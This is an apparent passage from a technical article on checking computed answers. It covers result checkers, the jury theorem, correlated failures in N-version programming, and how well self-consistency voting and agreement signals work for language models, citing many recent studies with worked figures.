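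Even in arithmetic, self-correction depends on the program being mostly right, and the program's answers alone can't establish that. The natural self-test is to pick random $x$ and $y$ and check whether $P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y)$. A program that passes nearly every time must agree with *some* function of the form $bx$ on nearly all inputs, but the test doesn't show that $b$ equals $a$. Suppose $P$ computes $8x$ instead of $7x$. It passes every linearity test, and self-correction for the input 10 returns 80 for every choice of $r$, so the vote is unanimous even though the correct answer is 70.

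The user can fix this with one fact from outside the program. If the user knows that $f(1)$ should be 7, it's enough to test whether $P(r + 1) - P(r) = 7$ for random $r$. A program that computes $8x$ gives 8 every time, so it fails the first test. The outside fact can be as small as a single number, but no amount of comparing $P$ with itself can replace it.

### Checkers have bugs too

A small checker is easier to get right than a large program, but people still get it wrong. Gyurova (2015), in *Efficient and Proven Verification of Unreliable Hardware Executions of Classic Algorithms*, studied checkers for programs running on fast but unreliable hardware. The checkers were about 35 times faster than the programs they checked for sorting, and about a million times faster for linear programming. But Gyurova observes that programmers asked to check a sorting program usually test whether the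 output is in order and forget to test whether it contains the original numbers. Such a checker accepts (1, 2, 4) as a sorted version of (1, 5, 2). A checker that also tests whether every output number appears in the input still accepts (1, 2, 2). The omission mattered in practice because, in most of the sorting errors that Gyurova observed, the output did not contain the original numbers.

Professional software has had similar trouble. LEDA, a commercial library of algorithms for networks and geometry, ships with result checkers. Neumann, Rizkallah and Schmidt, in *How to Trust the Output of Your Program*, report that LEDA's program for testing whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines contained an error that nobody found for years, despite intensive use. For the program that computes the largest flow a network can carry, LEDA's *Checking the Result of Maximum Flow Algorithms*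 recommends the accompanying checker as simpler and less error-prone than the computation itself. Guo, Mukhopadhyay and Cukic (2004), in *Does Your Result Checker Really Check?*, examined several LEDA checkers with formal methods and found a logical error in a checker for maximum flow. This shows that a simple checker can still be wrong, though one error in a handful of case studies doesn't give a failure rate or refute LEDA's advice.

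Because checkers are short, people can verify them more thoroughly than the programs they check. Gyurova built a tool that compares a checker with a trusted reference program on all inputs up to a certain size. Namjoshi and Zuck proved their sorting checker correct with a proof assistant, a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks each step. These tools can also have bugs, and Namjoshi and Zuck doubt that any fully trustworthy core could perform every check. They suggest passing the same certificate through several independent tools, which is possible because a certificate depends only on the specification. Requiring every tool to accept an answer makes it less likely that a bug in one of them will let a wrong answer through, but none of them would catch a mistake in the specification.

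## When agreement between answers is evidence that they are right

Several independent tools are safer than one because a bug in one is unlikely to be in all the others. Self-consistency applies this reasoning to a language model by treating agreement between sampled answers as a sign that they are right. The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on how the errors in those answers are related.

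### When a vote beats a single answer

The Marquis de Condorcet proved the first result of this kind, now called the jury theorem, in 1785. Suppose that $N$ jurors, an odd number, choose between two options, and each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is

$$P_N = \sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

With $p = 0.7$ and five jurors, the chances of exactly three, four and five right votes are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so the majority is right 84% of the time. With eleven jurors it is right 92% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as the jury grows. If $p$ is below one half, adding jurors makes the majority less likely to be right. At $p = 0.4$, the majority is right 32% of the time with five jurors and 25% with eleven.

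Most questions people put to a language model have more than two possible answers, and this makes voting easier. The right answer only needs more votes than the most popular wrong answer, not more than all the wrong answers combined. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time. The right answer is the most common one, so a plurality vote will find it given enough samples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same figure of 0.3 to explain why voting works for models that are usually wrong.

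The number of samples needed depends on the margin $\gamma$, the gap between the shares of the two most common answers. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that with $K$ samples and $m$ possible answers, the vote returns the most common answer with probability at least

$$1 - (m-1)\,e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$$

In the example, $m = 8$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, so 300 samples guarantee a 98% chance that the vote picks the model's most likely answer. Far fewer are usually enough. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) uses a rougher rule that requires a gap of two standard errors on each side, and about 58 samples meet it here. If the runner-up had 28% instead of 10%, the rule would require more than 8,000 samples.

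In practice, plurality voting can find the right answer even when no answer has a majority. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 answers from a small Llama model to each of 500 mathematics problems. The right answer had a majority on only 20% of the problems but was the most common answer on 45%.

How much agreement is enough to trust the winner? Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, show that it depends on how widely the wrong answers scatter. Let $\beta$ be the share of the most popular wrong answer and $P(a^*)$ the share of the right one, and define the spread $L$ as the largest number for which

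$$\beta \le \frac{1 - P(a^*)}{L}$$

If the most common answer is wrong, its share is $\beta$, which can't exceed $1/L$. So an answer with a share above $1/L$ must be right. When the errors divide equally between two wrong answers, $L = 2$ and any share above 50% is enough. When all the errors are the same, $L = 1$ and no share is high enough to show that the answer is right.

Khanbayov and Kurban measured $L$ for three models that answer questions about charts. They drew the charts with a program, so they knew the exact answers. On questions where the most common answer was wrong, the median $L$ was between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model, which puts the threshold at 67% to 75% agreement. Half of those questions had a lower $L$, so their threshold was higher. A user can't calculate $L$ for a new question without knowing its answer, so they have to set the threshold using questions with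 known answers, and it may not fit other questions.

Small samples also exaggerate agreement, because chance inflates the leading answer's share. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the more common answer in a set of five samples has an average share of 69%.

### What more samples reveal

For a given question, samples from one model are independent because the system makes new random draws for each one. Bay and Yearick tested this by comparing five runs on the same problems. The model's success rate on each problem hardly changed from run to run, and the correlation within a problem was about 0.0007.

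This looks like the independence that Condorcet assumed, but he also assumed that each juror is more likely to be right than wrong on every case. A language model's success rate varies by question, and on some questions its most common answer is wrong. Taking more samples only identifies that answer more reliably. Bay and Yearick prove that as the number of samples grows, the accuracy of a plurality vote approaches the share of questions on which the most common answer is right.

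Suppose a test has two options per question. Each sampled answer is right with probability 0.8 on 60% of the questions, and is right with probability 0.2 on the other 40%.

| Samples per question | Easier questions right | Harder questions right | All questions right | Jury theorem with $p = 0.56$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 56% | 56% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | 59% | 61% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 60% | 73% |
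| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The last column is wrong because it applies the average success rate of 0.56 to every question. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* states that if a model is right with probability above 0.5, voting approaches 100% accuracy. That is true when the probability is for a single question, but not when it is an average score on a benchmark. On the harder questions, at least one of 25 samples is right 99.6% of the time, but the vote almost never returns the right answer.

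*The Hitchhiker's Guide* also claims, wrongly, that accuracy always improves with more samples. If half the questions have a success rate of 0.9 and half have 0.45, one sample gets 67.5% right on average. A vote of five samples gets 70%, because accuracy on the first group rises faster than accuracy on the second falls. With unlimited samples, overall accuracy drops to 50%.

Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that Condorcet's jury theorem assumes no shared influence comes between the truth and the jurors' votes. But jurors in a courtroom all see the same evidence, and if it is misleading, adding jurors makes the wrong verdict more likely. For repeated samples from a model, the shared evidence is the question and everything the model learned in training.

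Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that the theorem's two assumptions, independence and competence, are in fundamental tension. The table shows this tension. The samples for each question are independent, but on 40% of the questions they are usually wrong. Averaged over the test, the samples are right more often than not, but they are not independent, because two samples tend to succeed or fail on the same questions.

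### How many votes correlated voters are worth

Let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two voters' chances of being right, across many questions. If each voter is right with probability $p$, the variance of the share of right votes among $N$ voters is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\big[1 + (N-1)\rho\big]$$

The fraction is the variance for independent voters. The bracket comes from the pairs of different voters. There are $N(N-1)$ of these if we count each pair in both orders, and each adds $\rho\,p(1-p)$ to the variance of the total. The group's vote share therefore varies as much as that of a smaller group of independent voters, whose size is

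$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.3$, 40 voters count as about three. Even an unlimited number count as only $1/\rho$, or 3.3.

The formula applies when we compare voters across questions, as with a panel of people, programs or different models, and when we use repeated samples to estimate a model's average score. Bay and Yearick found correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 between samples on the same mathematics problem, compared across a benchmark. At those correlations, 10,000 samples per problem estimate the average score about as precisely as two independent ones would, so a tester should add problems instead of samples.

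The formula does not show how often a vote will be right. Repeated samples on any one question are uncorrelated, so the formula counts 40 samples as 40 full votes. But if the model's most common answer to that question is wrong, the vote will probably select it.

Even across questions, $p$ and $\rho$ don't determine the limit of voting accuracy. In the table's example, $p$ is 0.56 and $\rho$ is about 0.35. If half the questions instead have a success rate of 0.854 and the other half 0.266, $p$ and $\rho$ stay the same, but accuracy with unlimited voting falls from 60% to 50%, below the 56% accuracy of a single sample.

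### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Engineers faced the same question decades ago with N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system runs every version and uses the majority output. Early analyses assumed that the versions would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption directly.

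In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads radar points, checks fifteen geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each finished program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the 241 values each program produced per input with those from a heavily tested reference program.

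The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. To test independence, Knight and Leveson calculated the probability that two or more programs would fail on the same input if their failures were unrelated:

$$P_{\text{more}} = 1 - P_0 - P_1$$

Here $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the probabilities that no program fails and that exactly one fails, based on each program's own failure rate. If failures were independent, about 127 inputs would be expected to cause multiple failures, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?*. The actual number was 1,255, and eight programs failed together on two of those inputs. That count was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

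Their preliminary analysis found that about half of the faults involved two or more programs, and every shared fault they found at that stage involved programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not with rounded numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Susan Brilliant, Knight and Leveson later found, in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990), that programs with different logical errors could still fail on the same inputs, because certain special cases caused trouble in several parts of the problem.

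Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming at UCLA, and his former students criticised Knight and Leveson's experiment. They argued that the students in the experiment had followed a casual process with too little testing, that a six-page specification left little room for diversity, and that experiments at UCLA had given different results. One of the former students, Mark Joseph, also objected that Knight and Leveson counted a system as failing when most versions failed, even if the versions' wrong outputs differed.

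Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered each point:

- The students had tested their own programs before the 200 acceptance tests, and the programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that published failure rates.
- The specification was short because it left the choice of algorithm to the programmers. UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms, which reduced diversity.
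- They found no evidence that the UCLA experiment had tested for independence. Avizienis and his former student Michael Lyu had counted identical faults in its programs, whereas a vote depends on whether programs fail on the same inputs.
- If most versions fail, the system can't do its job, whether or not their outputs match. A new vote on each output separately gave identical results.

The strongest support for Knight and Leveson comes from a replication by a NASA-led group that included one of their critics, John Kelly. The group collected the same kind of data from 20 programs written at four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The critics could still be right that a stricter process would reduce shared failures, but Knight and Leveson knew of no controlled experiment that showed this.

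Voting reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment, but by much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. Their reply gives an average failure rate of about 700 per million for single programs and 40 per million for groups of three, about a 17-fold improvement. With independent failures, the rate for groups of three would have been only about one per million, given how often each program failed.

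### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write and test code. They gave the original specification to 23 models through five agent systems, including Claude Code and Codex, and asked each model for three programs, one each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests and went on to one million random inputs.

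Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed, but the other 21 often failed on the same inputs. At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with about 115 such inputs expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the programming language or the agent system did not remove the overlap. Of the 146 pairs of programs written in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake, made by many programs, was to draw the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. The two circles are sometimes different.

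Voting in threes still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of the single-program average. The worst groups of three failed 419 times, and the 95th percentile was also 419, which suggests that a cluster of programs shared one set of failures that voting couldn't remove.

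Ron and colleagues trace some of the other shared failures to the specification, which was ambiguous about how to compare angles. Knight and Leveson had thought none of the shared faults they examined came from the specification. The new study covers one problem, with one program for each combination of agent system, model and language, so its exact rates may not hold for other tasks.

### An information limit on repeated self-critique

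Correlated errors also limit what a model can learn by judging its own answer again and again. Andrew Brilliant (2026), in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, a preprint without peer review, tries to make this precise. Let $T$ record whether an answer is correct, $G$ be the answer, and $S$ be the verifier's score. Let $Z$ stand for the blind spots that generator and verifier share, such as a type of problem on which both tend to go wrong. The mutual information $I(T; S \mid G)$ measures how much the score reduces uncertainty about correctness, in bits, for someone who already has the answer. Brilliant's bound is

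$$I(T; S \mid G) \le I(T; Z \mid G)$$

So the verifier's score can't reveal more about correctness than the blind spots do. The proof assumes that once we know $G$ and $Z$, the score adds nothing more about $T$. Under that assumption, $S$ and $Z$ together carry exactly as much information about correctness as $Z$ alone, and $S$ by itself can't carry more than the two together. The same argument covers any number of critiques. If $A_1, \dots, A_k$ are the accept-or-reject verdicts from $k$ rounds, then

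$$I(T; A_1, \dots, A_k \mid G) \le I(T; Z \mid G)$$

Brilliant concludes that $k$ acceptances give no more information than one, but that is a stronger claim than the bound supports. If each critique gives a noisy indication of $Z$, a second critique can add information to the first. The bound only limits the total information, much as repeated sampling can reveal a model's most common answer but nothing beyond it.

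The bound depends on the assumption, which excludes a verifier that can notice errors by some route other than $Z$. Running a test or consulting a proof checker provides such a route, and Brilliant accepts that the bound doesn't apply to verifiers that do this. He expects a fresh context to help only partly, because a model with the same weights has some of the same blind spots. Calculating the bound requires measuring how much $Z$ reveals, and he reports no controlled experiments. He notes that the bound is zero if $Z$ reveals nothing about correctness beyond what the answer does, but he defines blind spots as regions where errors are much more common, so $Z$ would normally reveal something.

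A second result needs no assumption about blind spots. If a verifier accepts 99% of wrong answers, an acceptance provides at most 0.014 bits of evidence, which multiplies the odds that the answer is right by no more than about 1.01. An acceptance from Gemma in the trivia experiment multiplies the odds by 1.44. If a user asked Gemma three times, got three acceptances and treated them as independent, they would calculate a 90% probability that the answer is right. If the model gives the same verdict each time, the true probability is still 82%, the same as after one acceptance. Brilliant calls this confidence amplification.

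This result limits only how much evidence an acceptance provides. A single rejection by Gemma multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by 16, which is four bits of evidence.

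## Measured gains from repeated sampling and voting

Self-consistency is the easiest check to build, because a program only has to count answers and nothing has to judge them. The procedure is:

1. Write a prompt that asks the model to show its working before it gives a final answer.
2. Send that prompt several times at a temperature above zero, so that each call produces a separate solution.
3. Extract the final answer from each solution and ignore the working.
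4. Count equivalent answers, such as "0.5" and "1/2", as the same.
5. Return the most common answer, with a fixed rule for breaking ties.

If five solutions end in 18, 26, 18, 14 and 18, the system returns 18. A program must be able to tell whether two answers match, so the method suits numbers and multiple-choice options better than essays.

Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2023). Their best-known result is for PaLM-540B, a Google model from 2022, on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. Voting over 40 solutions instead of using a single one raised accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%, which cut the error rate by 41%.

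PaLM's first answers were wrong on more than 40% of these problems, so voting had many errors to correct. Newer models have less room to improve on problems like these, and many now reason at length before answering. That reasoning could make voting less useful if it repeatedly leads a model to the same wrong answer.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Reasoning models usually differ from other models in training data, size and much else, so comparing the two groups can't isolate the effect of reasoning. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) avoided this problem by using Qwen3, a family of open models that can answer with or without written reasoning from the same weights. Althoubi tested two sizes of Qwen3 in both modes, plus four other models, and collected eight answers from each of these eight setups to each of 1,171 problems,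 for a total of 74,944 answers. The problems came from five benchmarks. MATH-500, AIME and AMC contain competition mathematics with open-ended answers, GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options, and MMLU-Pro covers many subjects with ten options.

A vote can outweigh wrong answers more easily when they are scattered. To measure this, Althoubi defines a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random, are identical. If a model gives $n$ wrong answers to a problem, and $n_a$ of them are the particular answer $a$, then

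$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose the wrong answers are a, a, a, b and c. There are $5 \times 4 = 20$ ordered pairs, and $3 \times 2 = 6$ of them match, so the index is 0.3. Five identical wrong answers would give 1, and five different ones would give 0.

Testing two model sizes on five benchmarks gave ten comparisons between reasoning on and reasoning off. The index was higher with reasoning on in all ten, by a median of 0.133. For the smaller Qwen3 model on GPQA-Diamond, it rose from 0.650 to 0.771. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, all ten would favor reasoning about once in 1,024 tries. Althoubi acknowledges that they aren't fully independent. Four of the differences are small enough that chance could explain them individually, so the evidence comes from all ten going in the same direction.

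The choice of problems explains little of the effect. Reasoning fixes many errors, and those that remain may be on problems with one especially tempting wrong answer, so Althoubi repeated the analysis using only problems on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems left, by a median of 0.124. However, the same-weights comparison still covers only one family of models.

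In these results, voting helps reasoning models at least as much as other models, relative to how much each could still improve. On MATH-500, a vote of eight adds an average of 1.1 points for the four reasoning models and 3.5 points for the four without reasoning, but the reasoning models already get about 96% right with one answer. As a share of the gap between single-answer accuracy and 100%, the average gains are 25.0% for the reasoning models and 24.9% for the others. On the other four benchmarks, the shares are 16% for the reasoning models and 9% for the others.

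Althoubi explains this as two effects that roughly cancel. When a model usually gets a problem wrong, more uniform errors make it harder for the right answer to win the vote. But reasoning also leaves fewer such problems. Averaged over the ten Qwen3 comparisons, the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. The evidence for the harmful effect is weaker. On these problems, the vote found the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for non-reasoning models, a difference that could be due to chance ($p = 0.10$).

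### How often strong agreement is wrong

Many systems also use agreement as a confidence score and accept an answer if most samples give it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* tested this practice on 265,000 answers that 53 students collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question in each run. The correlation between agreement and correctness never exceeded 0.6, and it fell to 0.20 for the full GPT-4.1 model on GPQA-Diamond. In 77% of that model's runs on these questions, at least 80% of the samples gave the same answer. That answer was wrong in 48% of those runs.

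When prompted to reason step by step, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached 80% agreement in only 59% of cases, but just 28% of those answers were wrong. So a fixed rule such as "accept at 80% agreement" can produce very different acceptance and error rates for two models from the same developer.

Some of the agreement between samples comes from where an option appears in the list. In a follow-up test, the study shuffled the options of 48 GPQA-Diamond questions twice and drew 50 samples for each order. A model that can reliably answer a question should choose the correct option wherever it appears. GPT-4.1 mini's majority choice had the same content across all orders for only 35% of the questions, and the full model's did for 56%. Both models also chose option D only about 15% of the time, whichever answer was there, compared with 25% for an even spread. The mini model's voting accuracy fell from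 50% to 29% after shuffling, but with only 48 questions the margins of error overlap. If a system always shows the options in one order, agreement between samples can therefore reflect a preference for certain letters rather than confidence in an answer.

The 48% error rate may not hold for GPT-4.1 in general, because the students wrote their own prompts, may have shared code and did not record which version of each model they used. A minority of the GPQA-Diamond questions may also be ambiguous or marked with the wrong answer. In a small repeat with a recorded version, the full model again gave more consistent answers than the mini model but was no more accurate. Both answered 48% of the questions correctly. The main data also include no reasoning models. A rough check on three Claude models that reason internally found error rates of 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6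 when agreement was at least 80%. That check used only ten samples for each of 48 questions.

Agreement between samples looks less informative on multiple-choice tests than on open-ended questions, because models sometimes guess correctly. Researchers often measure a confidence signal by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one. In Althoubi's data, agreement had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 for the Qwen3 models on MATH-500, but only 0.61 to 0.80 across the eight models on GPQA-Diamond, which is multiple-choice.

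He estimates how much guessing matters with a simple model. Let $a$ be a model's accuracy and $c$ the chance of guessing correctly. If the model knows the answer to a fraction $K$ of the questions and guesses the rest at random, then

$$K = \frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google, got 38.6% of the GPQA-Diamond questions right, where random guessing would get 25%. That gives $K = 0.18$, so more than half of its right answers were lucky guesses. Nothing in the model's own output can separate a lucky guess from an unlucky one, which limits the AUROC to about 0.735. Gemma's actual AUROC of 0.605 is still poor, but it is only about 0.13 below that limit.

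### Why samples agree on a wrong answer

The simplest explanation for agreement on a wrong answer is that the model gives one answer to a question more often than any other, so independent samples often repeat it. Zhang, Tang and colleagues tested how much this explains in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026). For each question, they used a model's other runs to estimate how often it gives each answer. They then simulated independent votes at those rates and compared the level of agreement in simulated and real runs that chose a wrong answer.

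For each of five open models, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement on both GPQA-Diamond and AIME. For the students' GPT-4.1 data, it reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA-Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME. Each student's prompt may have shifted the model's preferences, and when Zhang and colleagues let preferences vary between runs, the simulation produced more than enough agreement to account for the rest on AIME. These results are consistent with repeated samples being independent draws from one distribution, but they don't explain why a model prefers the wrong answer.

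In the extreme case, every sample is wrong in the same way. Tan and colleagues studied these errors in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025). They drew fifteen samples per question and called an error self-consistent if all fifteen were wrong and meant the same as the model's answer at temperature zero. According to Althoubi's summary, they tested semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning and flags a question when the answers spread over many groups. Its AUROC was 0.88 for ordinary errors but 0.46 for self-consistent ones, slightly below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

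The low score mostly follows from the definition, because a detector that looks for disagreement will fail when there is none. More importantly, self-consistent errors stayed as common or became more common in larger models, so better models alone are less likely to solve the problem. Tan and colleagues recommend an external verifier for these errors.

### Voting can hurt most questions and still raise the average

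Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting makes the right answer less likely. For each of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, he drew at least 64 answers from each of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. He then compared the expected accuracy of one sample with that of a vote over 64. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

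Yet average accuracy rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains were larger than the losses. If the right answer makes up 20% of the samples and a wrong answer is more common, voting over many samples can lower accuracy on that question by at most 20 points, but if the right answer is the most common at 40%, voting can raise it by almost 60.

The count of harmed questions includes very small losses, such as a fall from 2% to zero. So for someone who can't tell which questions voting will help or harm, voting was still the better choice on average. Llama is also a weak test, since its single-sample accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

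A user who knew which questions to vote on could do much better. When Bahuguna used the correct answers to pick the best number of samples for each question, Qwen's accuracy rose to 48.6% and Llama's to 44.0%. He thinks these figures are somewhat too high, because he used the same samples to pick the number and to measure accuracy. He more cautiously estimates a gain of 10 to 14 points over a single sample.

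The next experiment tested whether a rule could get some of that gain without access to the correct answers. The rule drew eight samples and accepted the leading answer if at least 75% of them agreed. Otherwise, it voted with 64 samples. Qwen's accuracy was 36.8%, compared with 36.9% when always using 64 samples, and Llama's was also almost unchanged. But the rule used 37% fewer samples for Qwen and 29% fewer for Llama.

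Bahuguna does not explain why agreement is such a poor guide on these questions. Althoubi proposes that reasoning causes this by making errors more alike. That can't be the whole explanation, since neither of Bahuguna's models is a reasoning model.

Stronger models have the same problem, although they make fewer errors. Bahuguna cites a test in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about 90% of financial questions correctly. The testers reworded each question without changing its meaning and checked whether the answers stayed the same. About 60% of all errors occurred on questions where the models were at least 80% consistent. Those errors made up about 6% of all answers, so a consistent answer was still very likely to be right, but a consistency filter would have missed most of the errors.

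### Confidence adds little to the vote

Votes can also be weighted by how confident the model seems in each sample. Althoubi tested seven such weightings, including ones based on the length of the answer, the probability of its words and the number of hedges such as "maybe". He used eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations of weighting, model and benchmark beat a plain vote after he corrected for the number of tests. Even without the correction, only five had $p < 0.05$, while chance alone would produce about 14.

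The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases. Disagreements were so rare that the tests could have missed a very small benefit. The tests also covered only weighting, and a method that discards low-confidence samples before the vote might do better.

Bahuguna's measurements suggest why confidence helps so little. For Qwen2.5-7B, he compared the probability of the option letter the model wrote with the probability of the next most likely letter. Even in samples that disagreed with the most common answer to their question, the median odds in favour of the chosen letter were at least about 780 million to one. The model's working seems to have settled the answer by the time it writes the letter, so the model is almost certain of whatever answer that working led to.

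Across questions, right answers had very high confidence slightly more often than wrong ones. But when Bahuguna compared right and wrong samples for the *same* question, he found no detectable difference in confidence. A weighted vote chooses between samples for one question, so confidence can help it only if right samples tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones for that question.

A confidence signal may even reverse its meaning when reasoning is turned on. Althoubi fitted a formula that combined six signals to predict whether an answer was right. For the smaller Qwen3 model, a high probability for the final answer raised the predicted chance of a correct answer with reasoning off and lowered it with reasoning on. The sign didn't change for the larger model, so the reversal may not be general, but developers can't assume that weights set for one mode will work in the other.

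### Declining to answer when runs disagree

A system can also use disagreement between samples to decide when not to answer. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) compared this use with voting in tests on agents, which are language models that work through a task in several steps and use tools. The agents could search a set of articles, read one and submit an answer. Four models ran ten times on each of 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one article.

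| Model | Accuracy of one run | Vote of three runs | Accuracy when all three agree | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting across three runs added 0.1 to 2.0 points. For three of the models, answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points, but the system answered only 54% to 62% of the questions. The same rule raised Gemini's accuracy by barely more than one point. Mehta found that Gemini's sequence of actions was a better signal. When its ten runs followed at most two different sequences, 86.5% of its answers were right, compared with 41.2% when they followed four or more.

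The higher accuracy is measured only on the questions that the system answers, which tend to be easier. Across all 200 questions, a single Llama run gives a wrong answer to about 26%. Requiring agreement cuts this to 7%, but it also cuts the share of right answers from 74% to 47%. If leaving a question unanswered does no harm, requiring agreement is worthwhile for Llama only when a wrong answer does at least 1.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good. For Claude, which makes fewer errors to begin with, the figure is about 2.5. That trade might be acceptable for checking drug interactions, but probably not for a trivia app.

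Neither voting nor abstaining catches an agent that makes the same mistake every time. For each model, 5.5% to 10% of tasks had a wrong majority answer even though the runs followed at most two different sequences of actions. Some of these apparent errors came from the scoring, which marked "Pasek and Paul" wrong because the expected answer was "Pasek & Paul". Mehta estimates from one person's review that about 30% of the consistent errors on the hardest questions were of this kind.

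Increasing the number of runs to ten helped some models. Voting then added 4.4 points for Llama and 2.0 for Claude, but it lowered Gemini's accuracy by 0.4. Mehta contrasts the small gains from three runs with the 5 to 17 points that Wang and colleagues reported for questions answered in a single step. Mehta argues that an early wrong action commits an agent to the wrong path. That is plausible, but the two studies used different tasks, models and numbers of samples, so the contrast doesn't show that working in several steps weakens voting.

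### A vote among fifteen models

Voting across different models can be less accurate than using the best model alone, even though different models might make more varied mistakes than repeated samples from a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, without internet access. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time.

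The majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored almost ten points above their average accuracy of 74.6%, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting doesn't help is too strong. The vote lost to the four strongest models, whose answers counted no more than those of the weakest. Voting is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who has several models and doesn't know which is best. A modest set of questions with known answers would identify the best ones and make the vote unnecessary.

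When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found a similar overlap in a much smaller comparison. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed 14 of their shared questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. About five matches would be expected by chance, given how often each model chose each letter.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions. Manrique and colleagues take this oracle accuracy as a sign that the models collectively know the answers and that voting fails to recover them. But each question had four options, so 15 models guessing independently at random would include at least one right answer

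$$1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{15} \approx 98.7\%$$

of the time. The models clearly weren't guessing, since even the weakest was right on 57.7% of the questions. Still, oracle accuracy this high is no evidence of collective knowledge when there are many models and few options. It also gives a poor idea of what a better selection method could achieve, because a selector has to recognise the right answer when only one or two models give it.

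### What the extra samples buy

A vote of eight costs about eight times as much output as a single answer, and the same computing budget could pay for longer reasoning instead. Althoubi's results for Qwen3 on MATH-500 make it possible to compare the two, with the cost of eight samples taken as eight times the average for one:

| Qwen3 model | Reasoning | One sample | Vote of eight | Share of headroom up to 100% gained | Tokens for one sample | Tokens for eight |
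|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Off | 84.4% | 89.4% | 32% | 1,200 | 9,600 |
| 8B | On | 94.8% | 96.4% | 31% | 5,251 | 42,008 |
| 32B | Off | 85.4% | 89.8% | 30% | 878 | 7,024 |
| 32B | On | 95.8% | 97.0% | 29% | 4,376 | 35,008 |

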